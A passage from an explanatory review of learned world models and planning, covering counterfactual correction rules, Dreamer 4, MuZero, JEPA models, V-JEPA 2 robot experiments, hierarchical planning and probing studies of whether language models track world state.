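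The rule also needs suitable quantities. The cosine of a vehicle's pitch is a bad choice because it is the same for 10 degrees up and 10 degrees down. Pixels are also a bad choice because adding the difference between two images leaves a dark mark and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

### How well the rule works

The researchers tested the rule on simulated robots with hidden disturbances, such as an offset in a motor's target position. Existing image-recognition networks, which they left unchanged, turned each camera frame into a list of features. The researchers trained a world model on about 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator to predict the next frame's features, and trained a separate network to convert features into physical quantities such as joint angles. They found the true counterfactuals by replaying events with the same disturbance but different actions, and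 used these replays only to score the answers.

On four simulators, the world models explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes on their own and 86–96% with the rule. A predictor given the true simulator and its full state, but not the outcome, explained about half. When the researchers swapped in an outcome from a different disturbance, the rule's score fell to between −15% and 6%. A negative score is worse than always guessing the average. The improvement therefore came from information about the particular event.

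On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the rule reached only 71–74% with the standard amount of data and needed sixteen times as much to reach 90–94%.

The paper also tested *hindsight planning*, which is counterfactual planning in the strict sense. (Koen Holtman's safety design called "counterfactual planning" is a different idea.) The planner is given one action and its outcome, then a goal that some other action would have reached in the same event. It must find an action that would have worked. The rule succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the world model alone and 14–23% for a planner given the simulator but not the outcome. A planner given the simulator and the actual disturbance always succeeded.

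The table gives the results for one of the image networks. Each cell shows the variance explained, then the success rate in hindsight planning. The figures for the underwater vehicle come from a world model trained on four times the standard data.

| Simulated task | World model alone | True simulator, outcome unknown | World model with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 38%, 11% | 49%, 15% | 86%, 37% |
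| Ball in a cup | 42%, 10% | 51%, 15% | 94%, 60% |
| Reaching arm | 45%, 11% | 50%, 14% | 96%, 69% |
| Moving a glass of liquid | 42%, 13% | 51%, 19% | 95%, 62% |
| Underwater vehicle | 43%, 18% | 52%, 23% | 88%, 50% |

The learned model and the true simulator had different information, so the learned model's better result shows how much observing one outcome helps. It helped a lot here partly because the researchers had set the disturbances to account for about half of the variance. The rule would add less if disturbances were rare or small.

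The rule also failed where the theory predicted it would. When the disturbance scaled the robot hand's commands, as a worn motor does, the rule explained between −13% and 11% of the variance, while the world model alone explained 41–42%. On a task where a robot pushes a block, the rule did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with exact averages from the simulator, because small differences in the command determined whether the robot touched the block.

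Seeing what went wrong helped with later actions only if the cause persisted. When the planner could replay the same event, two more attempts raised the rule's success rate to 51–97%, while the world model alone stayed at 9–24%. In another test, where the planner took three steps in a row, the rule raised success from 4–25% to 11–51% if one fault lasted throughout. The rule made little difference if each step had a new disturbance. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4–15 percentage points, because the planner was correcting for errors that wouldn't recur.

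All these results come from simulations, and the rule covers only one step at a time. Control engineers have long used similar corrections, such as adjusting a machine's next run by the error in its last one. The paper mainly adds a proof of when the correction is justified and evidence that it works with world models learned from images. To use the correction on a real machine, someone still needs to know how the disturbance acts, and ordinary records of the machine's behaviour can't confirm that.

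### Reusing the same noise

Abduction is much easier when the question is about an episode that the model generated itself, because the model can record the hidden circumstances instead of inferring them. An interactive video generator produces each frame from the earlier frames, the latest action and random noise. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes storing this noise. To find out what would have happened if a player had kicked a ball at step 50, the generator returns to step 50 and continues with the new actions, reusing the original noise at every later step.

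Sharing the noise also makes some errors easier to detect. Suppose the ball knocks over a lamp while a cloud drifts past the window. The lamp should differ between the two versions, but the cloud shouldn't. If each version had its own noise, the cloud might differ by chance, but with shared noise, a different cloud means the model has let the kick affect something it shouldn't. Ma and colleagues turn this into a score by comparing the two versions outside the area that the action could have affected, which they find by running a simulator both ways. The score doesn't work if the action turns the camera, because the whole picture changes.

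The method gives an exact answer about what the generator would have produced, which may not be what would have happened in the real world. A generator can reuse its noise perfectly and still behave like world B when the truth is world A. Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the generator when its outputs match pairs of simulator runs that differ only in the actions. These pairs contain the information that ordinary recordings lack. So far they have only a small illustration in a grid world, with larger experiments still to come.

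Shared noise also helps ordinary planning, even if the generator pairs the outcomes wrongly, because the average difference between two plans doesn't depend on the pairing. Yang and colleagues show how much computation this can save. If the results of two equally variable plans have a correlation of 0.9 under shared noise, a planner needs only a tenth as many rollouts as with independent noise to tell which is better.

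### Which tasks need the strict answer?

Most planning before acting requires only predicting the effects of interventions. A robot choosing a route for tomorrow should compare the routes' spill rates, 26 per hundred trips on one and 8 on the other. It doesn't matter whether the 8 spills would happen on the same trips as some of the 26.

The pairing does matter if the goal is to avoid making any particular trip worse. In the bumped-table example, switching to the slow route prevents 18 spills in a hundred trips and never causes one. The same success rates would also fit a case where switching prevents 26 spills and causes 8 new ones. The net benefit is 18 in both cases, so an owner who only counts spills has no reason to care which is true. A hospital choosing between two treatments might care a great deal, because the 8 would be patients whom the old treatment would have helped. Yang and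 colleagues propose a planner that limits how often a change of plan does harm and describe how to test it, but they don't report any results.

Blame requires a strict counterfactual. If the robot would have spilled the coffee on the slow route too, the choice of route didn't make the difference. Zhang and colleagues mention accident investigations, safety audits and legal liability as cases where people need to know what would have happened on one particular drive. Credit for a success also requires a strict counterfactual, because a robot that took the quick route without spilling may have chosen well or been lucky.

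Learning from one failure only partly requires counterfactuals. If the spill is evidence that the wrist motor is worn, the robot can update its belief about the motor and plan the next trip with ordinary interventions. But it needs a strict counterfactual to work out what it should have done on the failed trip. If it can do that reliably, it can also use one spill to generate training examples for many routes it never tried.

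## How do machines learn a world model and plan inside it?

A robot needs a world model to generate training examples for routes it never tried. Researchers have several ways to learn one from data, which differ mainly in what the model predicts, but also in when the agent uses it. Zhu explains that an agent can consult its world model when it makes a decision, or use it earlier to train a policy on simulated experience.

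| Design | What it predicts | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | The next latent state and the reward | A policy that has practised on rollouts |
| MuZero | Rewards, likely final results and promising moves | A search through a tree of possible moves |
| JEPA models | The next latent state | A search over sequences of actions |
| Interactive video generators | The next video frame | A person or another system supplies the actions |

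(Some newer systems write their world model as program code instead.)

### Dreamer

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn to act by practising inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the fourth version, which learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training.

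Training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress each video frame into a latent state from which it can redraw the frame. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the previous ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In the second phase, the system learns to predict what the human players did, which gives it a starting policy. It also learns to predict rewards, which are points for completing tasks such as mining iron.

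The third phase is practice inside the world model. Starting from a moment in the recordings, the policy picks an action and the world model predicts the next latent state, and these two steps repeat. The reward predictor scores the rollout, and another network estimates the rewards that would follow it. Training then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while keeping the policy fairly close to the one learned by imitating human players.

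Dreamer 4 compares alternatives only during training. When it plays the real game, it acts directly from its policy and computes no rollouts.

The hardest test was finding a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in only 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, but no earlier agent had done so after training only on recordings. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and trained to imitate the same players.

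Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model separately, by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of Minecraft. In that earlier model, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's world model receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it can't reliably keep track of a chest the player walked away from a minute ago.

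Most of the training video didn't need action labels. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model achieved 85–100% of the accuracy gain it got from labels for all 2,541, depending on the measure. This matters because the internet is full of videos that don't record which buttons people pressed or which muscles they moved.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero. From a hidden state and a possible move, MuZero predicts the next hidden state, the immediate reward, the *value* (the total reward to expect from there on, such as a win or a loss) and which moves are worth considering next. Training checks only the last three, so the hidden state can represent the game in any way that makes those predictions accurate, and MuZero never learns to redraw the board.

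To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that look good or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. MuZero adds this position to the tree, and its network estimates the position's value. This estimate updates the average value of every move on the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and then favours the moves that the search visited most. These moves are usually better than the network's first guess, so MuZero trains the network to match the search results more closely, which makes later searches more efficient.

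MuZero matched its superhuman predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn them from play. In Go, planning with the learned model worked as well as planning with the true rules, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds a move after training with searches of about 0.1 seconds. On 57 Atari games, it beat the best model-free agent in 42. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, and performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, using its policy alone, because by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could add.

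The drawback of this design is that it ties the world model to one goal. Suppose a MuZero-style robot learned to carry the coffee past the cereal box. Its hidden state might leave out the box's flat top, which doesn't affect spills if the cup goes around the box. If someone then asked the robot to set the cup down on the box, it would need new training, much as a model-free robot would.

### JEPA and the problem of collapse

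A JEPA isn't tied to a goal, and it doesn't redraw anything either. An encoder turns each image into a latent state, and a predictor takes that latent state and an action and predicts the next one. The training error is the distance between the prediction and what the encoder outputs for the image that really came next:

error = ‖ predictor(encoder(image now), action) − encoder(next image) ‖²

Because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, the encoder and predictor can reach zero error by outputting zero for every image. This failure is called *representational collapse*. A planner using a collapsed model would score every plan as achieving every goal, because all latent states are identical. Dreamer avoids this problem because it is trained to reconstruct each frame from its latent state, which is impossible if that state is always the same.

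JEPA developers have several ways to prevent collapse. One is to take the targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights follow the first copy's with a delay, and never adjust the targets to make them easier to predict. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that theoretical understanding of why is limited. Another is to use an encoder already trained to recognise images and leave it unchanged, which limits the world model to what that encoder captures.

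LeWorldModel uses a more direct method, SIGReg, which measures the latent states of a batch of images along 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if the values don't form a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike in every direction and get a large penalty. If the values form the right bell curve in every possible direction, a theorem guarantees that the latent states as a whole have the intended spread. The training error is the prediction error plus a constant times this penalty. The model has only 15 million adjustable numbers, trains on one graphics chip in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large image encoders.

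Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee a useful latent state. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which encoders pass the SIGReg test but still leave out physical information that a planner needs. Extra training on physical quantities improved the predictions and the plans, especially when data was scarce, but someone has to decide which quantities matter.

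### Interactive video generators

Most interactive video generators now use *diffusion*, in which a network learns to remove noise from images. To make a new frame, the generator starts from pure noise and denoises it over several passes, guided by the earlier frames and the latest action.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 learned from a wide range of real videos and games and can generate many kinds of scenes. Hafner and colleagues couldn't compare it with Dreamer 4, though, because it accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which isn't enough to play Minecraft.

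Atlas, which World Labs released in September 2026, works from a *spatial context*, in which each image the user supplies has a position in 3D space. The user specifies exactly where the camera should go next, and Atlas generates up to a minute of high-resolution video from there. It can also output the scene as an explicit 3D model. In an example from World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), Atlas generated an aerial view from a single photo of a garden, showing the garden correctly but inventing its surroundings. When given photos of the cottage and the main house as well, it showed all three correctly.

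The company says that world models like this will help robots plan. When the action is a camera movement, the model predicts what the scene looks like from another angle. A robot also needs to predict what happens if it pushes a cup, and predicting a new view doesn't show whether generated video obeys physics well enough for that.

### Choosing an action with model predictive control

JEPA models don't come with a policy, so something has to search for good actions. The usual method is *model predictive control*, which means planning a few steps ahead, carrying out only the beginning of the plan, and then planning again. Inside it, a procedure called the *cross-entropy method* does the searching:

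1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal as latent states.
2. Draw a batch of random action sequences, using a bell curve for each action in the sequence.
3. Run each sequence through the world model, and score it by how far the final predicted latent state is from the goal.
4. Keep the best few sequences, and reset the centre and width of each bell curve to match them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
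6. Carry out the first action at the centre of the final bell curves, take a new image and return to step 1.

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup to a mark 10 cm away in two pushes. The cup slips a little, and the world model predicts that it will travel 80% of the length of each push. Both bell curves start with a centre of 5 cm and a width (standard deviation) of 3 cm, and the robot draws six candidates:

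| Candidate | First push | Second push | Predicted travel | Distance from mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cm | 4 cm | 4.8 cm | 5.2 cm |
| B | 5 cm | 8 cm | 10.4 cm | 0.4 cm |
| C | 8 cm | 4 cm | 9.6 cm | 0.4 cm |
| D | 5 cm | 6 cm | 8.8 cm | 1.2 cm |
| E | 9 cm | 8 cm | 13.6 cm | 3.6 cm |
| F | 1 cm | 7 cm | 6.4 cm | 3.6 cm |

The best three are B, C and D. Their first and second pushes each average 6 cm, so both bell curves move from 5 cm to 6 cm. The widths shrink from 3 cm to about 1.4 cm and 1.6 cm. The plan at the centre now misses the mark by 0.4 cm instead of 2 cm, and the next round will search more closely around it.

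If the robot stopped planning there, it would make the first push of 6 cm and look again. The model predicted that this push would move the cup 4.8 cm. If the table is wet and the cup moves 5.5 cm instead, the robot plans its next push for the remaining 4.5 cm, so the error doesn't carry over.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on real robot arms. The system, built at Meta, learned in two stages. First, the researchers used more than a million hours of internet video to train an encoder with up to a billion adjustable numbers. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the latent description of the missing parts. The network learned a lot about how things move, but nothing about the effects of a robot's actions.

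In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. The recordings contained only video and the gripper's position, with no rewards or task labels. The predictor learned from them how the latent state changes when the gripper moves, turns, opens or closes.

The researchers then ran the model on arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with one ordinary camera each. To choose an action, the planner tried 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds. The comparison system, Octo, is a vision-language-action model that had seen over a million robot recordings and imitates them. The table shows the success rates, averaged over 10 attempts in each lab:

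| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The figures are rough because there were so few attempts. They suggest that picking up and placing a box is easier than grasping one, which would be strange. But 62 hours is very little robot data, and the arms were handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms.

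However, the planner looked only one action ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied the longer plan as three images: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Someone also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which direction is forward.

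### Latent states or pixels?

Assran and colleagues also trained Cosmos, a video generator from the chipmaker Nvidia, on the same robot recordings and ran the same planner with it. Choosing one action took four minutes, so a pick-and-place attempt would have taken over an hour. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task.

LeCun, a co-author of that paper, thinks such results reflect a basic mistake. In *World Models*, his April 2026 slides, he lists video generation systems among the things that world models should not be and advises researchers to "abandon generative models". Besides the argument about irrelevant detail, he objects that predicting pixels can blur uncertain outcomes. If a cup balanced on a ledge is equally likely to fall left or right, a network that minimises its average pixel error will draw two half-transparent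 cups. A JEPA can learn a latent state that records that the cup fell but not which way.

He has some independent support. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a study of video models' latent states, in which the information useful for choosing actions came from training the models to predict rather than to reconstruct images.

Researchers who build pixel-generating models can reply that blurring is no longer a serious problem, because a diffusion model generates one possible future at a time instead of averaging them. When Hafner and colleagues trained policies to imitate Minecraft players, the internal features of Dreamer 4's world model were a better starting point than those of Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 had much more training. They conclude that learning to predict video also teaches a model things that are useful for making decisions. A model that has to redraw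 the scene also has less room to discard information than the JEPA encoders that left out physical quantities. It has to keep details such as the lettering on the cereal box, which would matter if someone later asked about nuts.

The comparison is also weaker evidence against Cosmos than it looks. JEPA developers ran it, apparently as the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and Cosmos could try only a tenth as many candidates. The difference in speed is still hard to dismiss, since V-JEPA 2 evaluated a candidate in about 2 milliseconds and Cosmos took about 300.

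The two sides are closer than LeCun's slogan suggests. Dreamer 4 also predicts latent states, and the researchers turn its imagined rollouts into images only for people to view. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the encoder should have to keep enough information to reconstruct the image. For a robot that has to choose its next movement in seconds, the evidence favours dropping that requirement. Speed matters less when training a policy in advance, and Dreamer 4 shows that an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels can work for that purpose.

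### Why planning is hard even with a good model

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need over 3,000 years. The cross-entropy method avoids checking them all, but it depends on plans getting better scores as they come closer to succeeding.

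The score often favors the wrong move. Suppose the goal image shows the cup on the right with the gripper beside it, and both are now on the left. Moving the gripper right without the cup immediately makes the picture look more like the goal, while reaching down for the cup does not. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead will choose the useless move, even if its predictions are perfect. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of planner gets stuck wherever no state within its horizon looks closer to the goal.

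Planners also exploit the model's mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent did. One cause is selection. Suppose 800 plans are equally good, but the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The plan with the best score is probably one with a large error in its favour. For N plans and errors with standard deviation σ, the best score overestimates the plan's quality by up to σ√(2 ln N) on average, which is about 2 cm for 8 plans and 3.7 cm for 800. Comparing more of these plans therefore makes the chosen one look better without improving it.

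Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, compared a planner's predictions with actual outcomes in a simulated maze. The planner started with random actions and adjusted them step by step to reduce the predicted distance to a subgoal. At 720 points in the maze, they reset the simulator and carried out the plans to measure the true distance in the model's latent space. The true distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

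The same world model could still compare plans that the search had not produced. Given eight action sequences from old recordings, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Given eight plans from the long search, it picked the best one only 12% of the time. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. But a search that keeps adjusting a plan will drift towards the plans that the model overrates most. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to propose plans similar to those in the recordings, and used the world model mainly to choose among them. This gave a true distance of 20.2, better than the search achieved with any number of adjustments they tested.

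No amount of ordinary training is likely to remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that, when the set of possible policies is large enough, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. A planner may still never find the wrongly ranked pair, and the mistake may be small. The paper also derives a safe horizon within which mistakes larger than a given tolerance can't occur.

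### Learning useful subgoals

*Hierarchical planning* is the standard way to plan over long horizons. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, which nobody plans one muscle movement at a time. The top level of the plan is to get to the airport and catch a flight, and lower levels cover getting down to the street and into a taxi.

This greatly reduces the search. Suppose the planner divides the 20-step plan, with 10 possible actions per step, into four stretches of five steps, and considers 10 possible subgoals for the end of each. It has 10⁴ sequences of subgoals to check and, after picking one, 10⁵ action sequences to check for each stretch. The total is 410,000 possibilities instead of 10²⁰.

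*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used this idea to let V-JEPA 2 plan without the human help. It adds a second world model that predicts further ahead, using compressed descriptions of whole movements. The first state in its plan becomes the subgoal for the original planner. Given only a picture of the final result, a real robot arm picked up and placed a cup in 70% of 50 attempts and a box in 60%, while the original planner failed every time. Two vision-language-action models that received written instructions instead succeeded 52% and 68% of the time with the cup, and 18% and 36% with the box.

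The upper level can use the same latent states as the lower one, or it can learn its own. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate latent space for each level. In a maze where a four-legged robot must reach a goal, the upper levels retained information about the robot's position and lost information about its legs, although no one had specified what to keep. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, and planning took less computation. With a shared latent space, three levels did only about half as well. However, the upper levels dropped details only when some things changed much faster than others. They dropped very little in tasks that involved moving objects by hand, which are the ones a kitchen robot would face.

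Choosing subgoals remains the weak point. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target 50 steps away. A single-level planner succeeded 52.7% of the time. Adding an upper level that proposed subgoals lowered this to 38.7%. When the researchers supplied real future states as subgoals instead, success rose to 73.3%. The lower level could follow good subgoals, but the upper level was again exploiting errors in its world model, choosing subgoals that scored well in the model but were hard or impossible to reach. In the maze experiments, some subgoals were inside walls.

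One remedy is to copy subgoals from people. *FF-JEPA* (2026) learns them from videos of someone doing the task, without needing action labels. This only works for tasks that someone has demonstrated.

He and colleagues instead train the upper level to predict where the lower-level planner will end up if it aims for a given subgoal. If a cup is blocking a drawer, an ordinary upper level might set the open drawer as a subgoal, and the robot will pull at the drawer without opening it. Their system predicts that the drawer will stay shut, so it moves the cup first. They prove that, under ideal conditions, each added level multiplies the distance the planner can cover, while the computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels. With a lower-level horizon of 5 steps and 4 subgoals per level, two upper levels would extend the reach to 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 steps.

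On a set of long simulated household tasks, the system succeeded 50.7% of the time. It needed about 44 times fewer model evaluations per decision than V-JEPA 2's planner at the same success rate. But it had to learn its own limits by trial and error, and it was given about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of tasks. That is practical in a simulator, but a real robot arm that took five minutes per attempt, roughly what V-JEPA 2 needs for one pick-and-place task, would need more than a month.

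## Do language models carry a coherent model of the world?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, whereas engineers designed Dreamer, MuZero and V-JEPA 2 to predict the results of actions. Researchers have argued for years about whether language models develop a model of the world anyway.

### Two views of next-word prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that good prediction requires a coherent model of the world. His example is a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. A system that can reliably predict the name has to work out who did it, which means keeping track of the suspects, their motives and where each one was. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, makes a similar argument to people who dismiss language models as autocomplete. He says a system has to understand the preceding words to predict the next one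 really well.

Sceptics think shortcuts can explain most of this success. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suspects that language models rely on many separate rules of thumb. Gary Marcus, who wrote the critique of mental simulation with Davis, points out that language models can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which a system that kept track of the board wouldn't do.

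The two views predict different results when a situation changes. If the road is closed, a shortcut like "after two lefts on this avenue, turn right" is useless, but you can still use a map to find another route.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known evidence for an internal model comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict the next move from lists of moves. Its training data didn't include the board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

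To find out how, the researchers used *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a network computes while processing a game and predicts something from them, such as whether a particular square is black, white or empty. If the probe predicts correctly on new games, the numbers must contain that information.

The first successful probes were fairly complicated, and simpler ones that just took a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the network recorded each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, not as black or white. The simpler probes worked once researchers trained them to predict whose disc it was instead of its color.

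A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered Othello-GPT's internal activity to match a board on which one disc had a different colour. The network's predictions shifted to fit the altered board. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it is much stronger evidence than the probe alone. Othello-GPT had learned to keep track of the board and was using that information to choose moves.

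The Othello network may still have been tracking the board with rules of thumb. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found "bags of heuristics" inside such a network. The two findings are compatible, because a network with enough rules about which discs flip when can work out the board accurately. The question is then how well the rules work in unusual games.

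### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this question using taxi rides. They mapped Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each ride as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". They then trained neural networks to predict the next direction, one on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million random routes.

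Both did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. In a hypothetical game, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

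Vafa and colleagues therefore used a harder test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, every continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 10% on recognising this, and the one trained on random routes scored 50%.

They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. The table shows how often the taxi still followed a valid route to its destination:

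| Chance of a forced random turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Even the network trained on random routes seemed to have learned a distorted map of Manhattan. To reconstruct a map from its routes, the researchers had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. They got a much better map from correct routes to which they had added random errors at the same rate as the network's.

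Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of this second network and found that the network did contain a good map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also "teleport" the taxi by editing the activity to match a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network then usually made the correct turn from the new intersection.

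Some of the network's errors occurred because it lost track of which intersection it was at. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can become stronger. This happens most on long rides that are still far from their destination, which made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions in one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a hard version of the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so this problem explains only some of the failures.

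This rebuttal doesn't apply to the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read off where a street leads for 89% of the streets they tested in the random-route network, but only 24% in the shortest-route network. The drop from 99% to 8% in the table does seem to reflect a missing map. A network trained only on the shortest routes may not need to learn where the other streets lead.

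Othello shows a similar pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on randomly generated games coped almost perfectly with moves that were forced on it, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both cases, the network trained on aimless behaviour learned more about the environment than the one trained on skilled behaviour. This could be a problem for language models, because people mostly write about sensible actions.

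### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also applies to falling apples. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could likewise go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them.

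In one study, researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance. The researchers then gave it some examples of a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should need very few examples, because the force follows from the masses and positions.

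The network predicted poorly, even for our own solar system. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

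In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of this failure on how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that symbol 3,500 was next to symbol 3,501. The network's internal map of space was still imprecise at the end of training. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so the network would learn to handle its own errors.

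They also varied how much of the orbit the network could see. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, because for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The part in brackets is how far the planet moved in the last step, and the acceleration comes from the force. When the network was given only two positions, a probe could explain 99.9% of the variance in the force. When it was given 100, the probe explained only about 90% of the variance in the force, but 99.8% of the variance in the shape of the ellipse. The network given 100 positions had learned something closer to Kepler's model, and its predictions were more accurate.

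So a network can learn a coherent model that isn't the one the researchers were looking for. Kepler's model is sensible for a network that only has to continue an orbit, but it wouldn't help much if a second star came near. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which can show that the network represents the force but not that it would use that information in a new task.

### From small networks to large ones

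Small networks are useful here because researchers know the true state of the board or the taxi and can check the network against it. Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn to track a state just by predicting sequences, but the network in the taxi study made nearly perfect predictions without having a usable map.

Neither result settles what the largest language models have learned. The taxi network was trained only on directions, while large language models are trained on text that includes street guides, rule books and physics textbooks. They can also reason in writing before they answer, or write a program to keep track of the state.

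There is some direct evidence about large models, but much of it is old. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. In the orbit study, they gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed because they couldn't recognise that it applied.

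More recent studies have language models build or run a world explicitly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models wrote world models as programs. For games, 134 programs passed the basic checks, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The differences were usually unneeded additions, which aren't always mistakes because there can be several reasonable ways to describe the same game. In open-ended situations, 10 of Claude's 11 programs included chance events, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

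*World Agent* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to keep a fictional world running, so that each event had the right consequences for later ones. Eight models did worse as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. All eight were weakest at checking whether one event could have caused another.

Language models can still be useful as world models if the task is narrow enough. Zhu describes research systems such as WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what an action on a web page would do before the agent takes it. These systems make the kind of prediction that LeCun says almost no agents can make, but only about web pages.

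### What-if questions in text

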